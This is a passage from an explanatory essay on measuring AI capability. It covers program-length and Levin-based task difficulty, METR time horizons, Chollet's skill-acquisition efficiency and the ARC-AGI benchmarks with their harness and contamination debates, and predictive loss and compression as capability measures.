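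These lengths are only upper limits. They also leave out running time, so when a program calls a model with billions of parameters, the computation isn't counted. The reference machine is Python with all its libraries, so code already in a library isn't counted either.

A Levin total of 30 could come from a 28-bit program that runs for 4 steps or a 4-bit program that runs for $2^{26}$ steps. Charles Bennett's *logical depth* distinguishes these cases by measuring the running time of the fastest program that prints an object and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one. If the three programs in the example all printed the same string, its depth would be $2^{40}$ steps for any $s$ below 8, and $2^{10}$ for $s = 8$, because the program that takes $2^{10}$ steps would then be short enough to count. A long random string is shallow because its shortest program just contains the string and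 prints it, but the string is still very hard to find by blind search. Depth therefore measures the work of carrying out a short solution and is a poor guide to the work of discovering it.

A program that prints "2" solves both 6 ÷ 3 and 1252 ÷ 626, so its length and running time don't explain why the second is harder. *Instance complexity*, which Pekka Orponen and colleagues defined for yes-or-no questions, is the length of the shortest program that answers a given question correctly within a time limit and answers every other question either correctly or with "don't know". Applied to division, this definition excludes the program that always prints "2", because it gets 8 ÷ 2 wrong.

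A program can still memorise one question and reply "don't know" to all the rest, so a question's instance complexity can't be much more than the length of the question and its answer. Hernández-Orallo suggests looking at the whole task instead. He takes the best policy for division at each level of tolerance, from the loosest to the strictest, and finds the first one that gets the question right. That policy's Levin total is the question's difficulty. A question counts as hard if only the policies for the strictest tolerances get it right, even if its answer is short.

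### An experiment with cellular automata

In his 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo tried to measure difficulty in a world small enough to test thousands of policies. The world is a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and its two neighbours' values. An agent sits in one cell, sees that cell and its neighbours, and can move and change the cell's value. It earns more reward when more 1s are close by. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random policies in a language of six instructions and ran each for 300 steps under four different rules. He estimated each policy's complexity by simplifying and compressing its program.

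The complexity of the simplest best policy was unreliable. Under rule 110, it was 7 in the sample of 1,900 policies and 15 in a sample of 9,500, because the larger sample contained a more complex policy that scored 0.81, while the best score in the smaller sample was 0.74.

He found a more stable measure by counting how many policies a searcher who favours simple ones must draw to have a 50% chance of finding one close to the best. The difficulty is the logarithm of that number. With a tolerance of 25%, a policy is close enough if its score is at least three quarters of the way from the average score to the best.

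| Rule | 1,900 policies: no tolerance | 1,900 policies: 25% tolerance | 9,500 policies: no tolerance | 9,500 policies: 25% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 3.55 | 5.44 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 8.34 | 10.54 | 9.39 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 3.10 | 12.42 | 8.87 |

In the smaller sample, the tolerance makes rule 110 the easiest environment instead of the hardest and cuts the search from about 480 policies to nine. In the larger sample, the search still takes about 470 policies, because the target depends on the best score found. That score is 0.81, and three quarters of the way to it is about 0.75, so the best of the first 1,900 policies wouldn't be acceptable even with the tolerance. Any estimate of difficulty based on the best known solution has the same problem, because finding a better solution can make the task look harder.

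Hernández-Orallo also compared difficulty with the complexity of the patterns each rule produces when no agent interferes, and found no clear relation. Four environments are too few to show that none exists, but the result fits the argument that a complicated world can be easy to do well in.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Once tasks have difficulties, a tester can group them by level and plot the share of tasks at each level on which a system performs acceptably. Hernández-Orallo calls this plot an *agent response curve*. It gives several possible measures of capability, which can rank systems differently. Suppose system A succeeds on every task up to level 10 and on none above it, while system B succeeds on 60% of tasks at each level up to 16 and on none above that. If capability is the area under the curve, A scores higher, with 10 to B's 9.6. If it is the highest level at which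 a system succeeds on at least half the tasks, B scores higher, with 16 to A's 10. If the threshold is 80% instead of half, A still scores 10, but B doesn't meet the threshold at any level.

The area gives every level the same weight, so a system that masters everything up to level 20 gets twice the score of one that stops at 10. Hernández-Orallo finds it more natural to give hard tasks at least as much weight as easy ones.

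The area under a system's curve is finite when difficulty is measured by length, even though there is no highest level. If a system's program is 80 bits long, it can't be acceptable on a task of difficulty 81, because the shortest acceptable policy for that task is 81 bits long. Its curve therefore has to reach zero by level 81. This guarantee is of little practical use for a language model, whose weights take up billions of bits. It also fails for Levin complexity, because a short program that runs for an enormous time may succeed on tasks of any difficulty. The tester then needs to set a time limit or give less weight to higher difficulty levels.

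Tasks within each level still need weights. Infinitely many tasks can have the same difficulty, so they can't all count equally, and Hernández-Orallo goes back to weights of $2^{-K}$ within a level. The simplest task of a given difficulty then counts most, such as a hard game with few rules. This is better than using those weights for everything, because trivial tasks end up at the lowest levels and impossible ones at infinity, so a tester can ignore both. The choice of reference machine still affects the weights, and it now affects the levels too.

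Calculating difficulties takes a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo answers that test builders can do it once, in advance, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are better than thousands of uninformative ones. This is convincing for letter series, but not for a task like running a shop, because nobody knows how to find the shortest acceptable program for it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids the problem by estimating how long a skilled person needs for each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures against the logarithm of that time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it completes every shorter task.

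Human time needs no reference machine, and most readers have some idea of what an hour's work is. But it measures only part of what Levin complexity does. METR times people who are already skilled, so its measurements leave out the years they spent learning, just as running time leaves out the search for the program. Human time also depends on what people are slow at. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, so a calculator program would have a long time horizon on a test full of such tasks.

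The result also depends on the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's earlier suite and 5 hours 20 minutes, or 11% longer, on the one METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The choice of tasks matters more for stronger models, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in the newer suite take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model attempted each of the five once, one more success would raise its success rate on them by 20 percentage points. An estimate of 16 hours or more therefore relies heavily on the model's results on shorter tasks, and on the assumption that its success rate keeps falling along the same curve as tasks get longer.

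### Whether longer solutions predict failure

If difficulty depends on program length and running time, language models should fail more often on tasks whose solutions are long or slow. Recent studies give this some support, although they use rough proxies for both. In *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models generally failed more often on mathematics problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions, though the trend was uneven. Every problem fitted well within the models' input limits, so those limits don't explain the trend. However, the number of words in a worked solution reflects how much its writer explained, and it is an open question whether length itself matters or is only correlated with harder mathematics.

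Code is closer to the theory, since the solutions are programs. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found 114 tasks in four coding benchmarks that no model it tested solved, and all but three came from the two benchmarks with the longest average solutions. Of those two, LiveCodeBench had solutions nearly twice as long as BCB-Hard's, but only 20% of its tasks went unsolved by every model, compared with 51% in BCB-Hard. One possible reason is that BCB-Hard tasks call on many software libraries. Using a library can make a solution shorter, but the model still has to know which library to use and how.

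In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a short program can have a long running time. The same few lines of code can list the moves for any number of disks, but moving $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. By program length alone, 15 disks are barely harder than three. Levin complexity rises by about one bit with each disk, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported that language models' performance collapsed on large puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the models knew the method, since they could write the short program, and stopped because the list of moves was too long. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the list for 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens. An earlier version of the comment wrongly assumed that models write out every intermediate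 position, but the point about the length of the final list doesn't depend on that assumption.

If the task is to print every move, a system that stops early has failed. But it has failed to carry out a solution, and a single total for length and running time can't distinguish that from failing to find one.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern across puzzles with strict rules. On most of them, models did well at low complexity, began to break rules or stop early at the middle levels, and beyond that often gave invalid or incomplete answers, even when allowed many tokens. The sharp drop came at a different level for each puzzle, so these levels don't form a common scale of difficulty. Levin complexity would be a better scale if the drops fell closer together on it, but none of these studies calculated it.

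## Scoring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A system may do well on a hard task because it learns quickly, or because its builders put most of the solution into it beforehand. Universal intelligence scores both cases the same. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a measure that separates them by defining intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, roughly how much new skill a system gains relative to what it knew at the start and what it learned in training.

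### The terms of the formula

The *scope* is the set of tasks on which the tester judges the system. For each task, the tester sets a skill threshold $\theta$. Let $s$ be the shortest program that reaches $\theta$, which is the shortest acceptable policy from the previous section. The other terms use *conditional complexity*, $K(s\mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when given $x$ as input. This is close to zero if $x$ contains $s$, and about $K(s)$ if $x$ contains no information about $s$.

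A system's *priors* are the share of $s$ that its initial state already supplies:

$$P=\frac{K(s)-K(s\mid \text{start})}{K(s)}.$$

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that knows the capitals of Europe pays nothing for it when it learns to juggle.

*Experience*, $E$, is the relevant new information the system receives in training, also as a share of $K(s)$. At each step, it is the amount by which the latest data reduce $K(s\mid\text{current state})$. Repeated information counts again only if the system has forgotten it.

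*Generalization difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond the training. If $r$ is the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations, then

$$G=\frac{K(s\mid r,\text{start})}{K(s)}.$$

If the test only repeats the training situations, $r$ already solves it and $G$ is close to zero. Chollet describes $G$ in prose as the share of the solution that $r$ explains, but his formula gives the share that $r$ leaves unexplained, and only the formula fits the name. He includes the initial state so that builders get no credit for novelty they prepared the system for.

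The intelligence of a system is then

$$I=\operatorname*{average}_{t\,\in\,\text{scope}}\left[\omega_t\,\theta_t\sum_{c}\Pr(c)\,\frac{G_{t,c}}{P_t+E_{t,c}}\right].$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the value the tester places on task $t$, and $\Pr(c)$ is the probability that training takes course $c$. The sum covers only courses that bring the system up to the threshold, so training that falls short of it adds nothing to the score.

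### Three learners

Suppose the shortest program that sorts parcels well enough is 200 bits long. Three learners all reach the threshold, and $\omega$ and $\theta$ are both 1.

| Learner | Relevant bits at the start | Relevant bits received | Bits left unexplained | $P$ | $E$ | $G$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 | 160 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Forgetful | 40 | 360 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
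| Prepared | 180 | 20 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The forgetful learner had to receive 200 bits again, which halves its score. The prepared learner needed the least training but scores lowest, because its builders had already built in most of what it needed. A test that counted only training would rank it first.

$P+E$ is at least 1 in every row because a learner that ends up with $s$ itself must have got those 200 bits from its initial state or its data, apart from lucky guesses. Chollet doesn't require learners to find $s$, since a longer program may also reach the threshold. For learners that do find $s$ without waste, the score is $G$.

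Because $K$ ignores running time, the formula has the same problem with chess. A learner that starts out knowing the rules has nearly all of the short brute-force solution, so $P$ is close to 1, $G$ is close to 0, and learning to play well adds almost nothing to its score. Chollet recognises that one could also measure efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk, but leaves these out of the formula.

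### What the tester still has to choose

Once a reference machine is chosen, program length determines $P$, $E$ and $G$, but not the scope, the values or the thresholds. The values are task weights in an average, so changing them can change which system ranks first.

Chollet accepts this dependence. He holds that a measure of intelligence has to state its scope, and he chooses a scope close to the human range. His measure therefore again relies on a distribution of human-relevant tasks, but it gives credit for learning a task instead of for being able to do it.

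### From bits to coloured grids

Nobody can compute $K$, so Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), a test meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is to recolour the largest shape.

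The tasks assume only *core knowledge*, which developmental psychologists think people have from very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed. If every test-taker has this knowledge and sees the same few examples, differences in skill should mostly reflect how well each one learns.

However, the score is just the share of tasks solved. The test doesn't measure $P$, $E$ or $G$ in bits, and Chollet admits that it doesn't quantify generalization difficulty and that its tasks may capture core knowledge imperfectly. The assumption of equal priors is plausible for two adults but much weaker for a person and a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

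### Three versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. The competition results and the launch score in this table come from its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
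| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The 2024 result used *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The competition scores don't show the limit of commercial models, which have since become much better at both versions.

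ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

When building it, the designers used program length only to check whether two games were too similar. Two games failed the check if the designers found a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game had a 1,000-character solution, the pair would fail if a single 1,000-character program solved both.

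### Counting actions

For each level, ARC-AGI-3 compares the system's number of actions $a$ with a human baseline $h$, the upper median number of actions among people who completed the level. The credit is $(h/a)^2$, up to 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%. Official runs stop after five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels at the human pace scores 40% for the game, and one that takes twice as many actions to complete them scores 10%. Another rule prevents extra efficiency on early levels from making up for later levels the system never reached.

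*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, expressed the hope that this score would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. The score penalises blind trial and error, but it counts every action the same, whether the action reveals a new rule, reveals nothing, or carries out a plan the player has already learned. An action is therefore not a unit of experience in Chollet's sense. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score also doesn't count internal computation, so a system can think for an hour to save one move.

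The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game it kept, and at least two of them had to finish a game for it to qualify. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a randomly chosen person could score well below 100%. Participants also earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves, so some may have tried moves to find out what a model would work out by reasoning.

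### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gave the best score at launch as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the foundation's April revision gives 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation designs each version to be easy for people and hard for AI, so a low starting score partly results from its choice of games and doesn't mean that AI had half a percent of human learning ability.

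The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%, and solved five games no model had solved before. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on its *harness*. ARC Prize uses this word for a scaffold, the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. With the Standard harness, the model must choose which notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

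With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But it was much less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

Newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* called the latest frontier model in December 2026. They have almost no room to improve on these games with the adapter, but they still have room with the Standard harness.

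### Whether the harness did the learning

The choice of harness changed Astra's score by 37 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the Standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the record depends on proprietary software that rival developers can't use.

In the foundation's early tests, a harness designed for a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness contained a strategy that people had found, and the strategy didn't carry over. The foundation therefore kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard at launch.

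OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official set-up understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it neither retained reasoning nor condensed histories. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are still not allowed, but testers may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and their cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

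This answer seems reasonable. People taking the test can remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a model that loses its reasoning has a handicap that is mostly unrelated to learning. The 99.9% is a fair result for Astra together with its memory system, but not a fair figure for ranking Astra against models tested without one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

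### Whether the model had practised

Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. A developer could also have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

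Such practice worsens the system's score in Chollet's formula because it raises $P$ and lowers $G$, but it can only help on the benchmark. The system is then a prepared learner, which needs few new examples because it has already received most of the solution.

*ARC-AGI-3* has 110 private games and only 25 public ones. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, and the official leaderboard never uses scores on the public set. These precautions make the games hard to memorise, but a developer could still invent thousands of games in the same format to train on. The foundation calls this overfitting and says it will discount it "to the extent possible".

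ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't describe its training data, so it can't settle the question. The report shows the model working out rules as it plays. In one game, Astra kept notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", its own shorthand for moving coloured mechanisms. This is good evidence that Astra wasn't recalling stored answers, but a model that had practised on many similar games might keep the same kind of notes.

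### What a near-perfect score would mean

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was a step change in how efficiently a model learns. The score supports the narrower claim that Astra needs fewer actions than the human baseline in new games of this kind. Either quick learning or extensive preparation would produce that result, but under Chollet's definition quick learning scores high and extensive preparation scores low. Telling them apart would require an estimate of Astra's priors, or games in which its training helped it no more than ordinary experience helps a person.

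Once a frontier model understands how a game works, its action count is generally within the human range. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. For frontier models, counting actions may therefore add less to a plain completion rate than the designers expected.

One can also reject the definition regardless of the scores. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. An expert who learns slowly but reasons well about a familiar subject would score low under Chollet's formula.

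ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and goals, so they cover only a small part of what people can learn. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where the tester may not know in advance what a good solution looks like.

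## Compression and predictive loss as measures of capability

Someone had to design every game in ARC-AGI-3 and pay people to play it. Text needs far less preparation, because every character in a document can be used to test how well a model predicts it from the characters before. A model's *predictive loss* is the average number of bits needed to encode what comes next using the probabilities the model assigned. Developers already calculate it throughout training. Some researchers also treat it as a measure of capability, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and doing either very well seems to require knowing what the text is about.

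### From probabilities to bits

Encoding a character takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. This is the same log loss that appears in Solomonoff's error bound. If the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three characters that occurred, encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, or 2 bits per character.

*Arithmetic coding* produces a file of about this length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the character that occurred, divides that part among the possible second characters, and so on. In the example, the interval might shrink to 0–0.5, then to 0.25–0.375, and then to 0.34375–0.359375, which is 1/64 wide. The encoder writes a binary fraction that identifies this last interval, here the six digits 010110. The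 decoder runs the same model, finds which character's interval contains the number, and recovers the text one character at a time.

The ends of the interval don't always line up with a short binary fraction, so the file may be slightly longer. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives its length as $-\log_2$ of the text's probability, rounded up, plus one bit. The excess is therefore at most two bits, however long the file is.

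A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If adding "u" to the end of a text makes its compressed version 1 bit longer, and adding "z" makes it 9 bits longer, the compressor in effect gives "u" a probability of 1/2 and "z" a probability of 1/512. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate the right half of a picture from the left half with gzip. The results were noisier than those of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, though neither program produced a coherent picture.

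No model can reduce the loss to zero on text that is partly random. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that assigns heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits per toss, which is the lowest possible. This minimum is called the *entropy* of the source. A model that assigns heads 50% averages 1 bit, and one that assigns 99% averages 0.68 bits, because its loss on each tail is 6.6 bits.

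### A corpus as a task distribution

Predictive loss is a weighted average over tasks. In each task, the model receives the text so far and assigns probabilities to the possible next symbols. Its loss depends on the probability it assigned to the actual next symbol. The *corpus*, the text used for the test, determines the tasks and their weights. If half of it is computer code, code has half the weight, and including a document twice doubles its weight.

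Language models predict tokens, and developers cut text into tokens in different ways. Suppose model A cuts a page of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and needs 3 bits for each, while model B cuts it into 200 tokens and needs 3.5 bits for each. A has the lower loss per token, but it needs 750 bits for the page and B needs only 700. Testers therefore divide the total by the number of characters. With $N$ tokens and $T$ characters, the number of *bits per character* is

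$$\text{BPC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which gives 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B. Some testers use bits per byte, which is almost the same for English text.

In each of these tasks, the model sees the true text up to the point it has to predict. When a model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own earlier output, and Delétang and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee good writing, though models with lower loss usually write better.

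### Whether the size of the model counts

In 2006, Hutter launched a prize for compressing an extract from English Wikipedia. The extract has been one gigabyte long since 2020. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, compressing data well means finding the regularities in it, so file sizes can replace the "slippery concept of intelligence" with hard numbers. The prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, also treats compression ratios as measures of intelligence.

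An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it. If the program's size didn't count, a contestant could put the whole encyclopedia extract in the decompressor and submit an empty file. The first winner, on an earlier file of 100 megabytes, had a compressed file of 16,898,402 bytes and a decompressor of 174,616 bytes. The record for the larger file fell from 110.8 million bytes in September 2024 to 100.4 million in July 2026, or about 0.80 bits per byte of the original.

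The rule keeps programs small. *cmix-obias*, the documentation of another entry from July 2026, lists a pretrained network component whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes, or about 11,500 parameters at two bytes each.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives their results as the compressed size divided by the original size, in percent. The last column also counts the model's parameters as part of the compressed size, at two bytes each.

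| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

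Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although its developers trained it mainly on text. The paper's abstract gives it lower rates, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed text better than gzip but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so a low loss on one corpus does not guarantee a low loss on another.

With its parameters included, Chinchilla needs more than 140 gigabytes to encode one gigabyte of text. Its compressed output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original text's size, so the savings would offset the size of the parameters after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* similarly calculates that if an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits per byte, the savings offset the added size after about 800 terabytes. It argues that the prize's size rule excludes the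 large models behind recent progress, and that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

The length of a *two-part code* is the size of the finished model plus its loss on the data. In a *prequential code*, the encoder starts with an untrained network, encodes a piece of text with it, trains it on that piece, and moves on to the next. The decoder repeats the same training as it recovers the text, so it needs only the short training program and the compressed text, not the finished model.

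Suppose a network with a million parameters learns from a text of a million characters. It averages 4 bits per character on the first 100,000 characters and 2 bits on the rest. The prequential code takes 2.2 million bits, plus the training program. A two-part code takes 16 million bits for the parameters and another 2 million for the text, which is more than the 8 million bits the text takes uncompressed at eight bits per character. The drawback of the prequential code is that decoding the text requires training the network again.

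The right code depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what an existing model can do has little reason to add the model's size to the code length, because the model has already been built. The two-part code, which does add it, mainly protects against memorised answers, and a tester can get that protection more easily by using text written after the model was trained. The prequential code is shorter for a network that learns quickly, since mistakes made early in training stay in the total. It comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and knowledge written into the training program lengthens the code much as priors count against a learner in his formula.

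### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested how closely loss on new text tracks benchmark scores. They collected recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, about 100 million characters or more of each, and measured the bits per character of 31 public models on this text. They also ran the models on 12 benchmarks in three matching areas, covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. They tested models specialized in coding or mathematics only on the benchmarks in that area. All 31 models were *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

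Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect falling line, and about −0.95 within each area. The models came from different developers and had different tokenizers and designs, so the result isn't specific to one model family.

The typical distance from the line was 3.1 percentage points. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, a model that is 2 points ahead of another on the line will actually score lower about a third of the time. Bits per character is therefore far better for distinguishing a weak model from a strong one than for ranking two models of similar ability.

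The correlation also depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers correlated more strongly with scores than compression of either alone. A tester who measures capability by loss therefore has to decide which capabilities matter before choosing the text.

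Three Qwen models from Alibaba scored higher on mathematics than the line predicted. Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. The Qwen models gave even these tokens unusually high probabilities, which suggests that the models had been trained on some of the questions. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. That was reasonable, though removing outliers also makes a correlation look stronger. The DeepSeek-Coder models likewise scored higher on coding than the line predicted. The researchers suspected task-specific training data but couldn't test for it.

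Huang and colleagues call the linear relation a universal principle, which goes beyond their evidence. Larger models with more training generally have lower loss and better scores, so loss and scores can be correlated across 31 very different models even if lowering the loss in some other way wouldn't improve the scores.

### A curved relation for code

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear relation. They thought this was partly because of how the models wrote their answers. Base models often wrote placeholders such as "todo" instead of code, or formatted their answers so that the test software couldn't extract a program. On one benchmark, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers came out empty.

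They therefore briefly trained every model further on the same 4,995 examples, hoping to teach the expected format without adding much knowledge. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell to one. They then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages, and measured bits per character on code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

This time the logarithm of the combined score was nearly linear in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal reduction in bits per character therefore multiplies the score by about the same factor. If one reduction raises a model's score from 20% to 25%, a second of the same size raises it to about 31% and a third to about 39%. The curve must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%. Over a narrow range, the curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line, which is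 how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result.

The success rate should curve upward as loss falls if a task has only one acceptable answer and the model samples each token from its own probabilities. The chance of success is then $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode that answer. For a ten-token answer, the chance is 0.1% at 1 bit per token, 3% at 0.5 bits and 50% at 0.1 bits. The logarithm of the success rate therefore rises linearly as the loss falls. But most coding tasks accept many different programs, so this explains at most the general shape of the curve.

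The evidence that the curve fits better than the straight line is suggestive. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but these seem to be in different units, because one fit predicts the logarithm of the score and the other the score itself. The logarithmic relation was also noticeably weaker for single tasks, and poor for the database language SQL, perhaps because the models had seen much less SQL than Python.

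### Small differences in loss

Later studies changed one part of training at a time, which is a better test of whether lower loss leads to better results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching limited training text, using models of different sizes. The results of all runs fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on unseen text. On benchmarks where small models score close to zero, the paper measured loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and these results also fell on one curve.

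*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used a stricter procedure, choosing the best training methods by loss alone and running no benchmarks until the end of the project. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks then followed much the same trends as loss, so the methods' gains were not limited to loss.

Small differences in loss predict accuracy less reliably. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every model trained with altered copies of the text beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%. The one with the lowest loss, 3.792, averaged 42.9%, but another with a loss of 3.870 averaged 43.3%. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models whose losses differed by 0.017. Each was better on some of the seven tasks, and their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%.

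Much of this may be noise in the benchmarks. The models in these two studies have only 150 million and 130 million parameters, and models that small do little better than guessing on some of the tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that averages over several tasks, and losses on the correct answers, are often more predictable than accuracy on one task. It found that the batch size with the lowest loss was generally also close to the best batch size for downstream tasks, though the task results varied much more.

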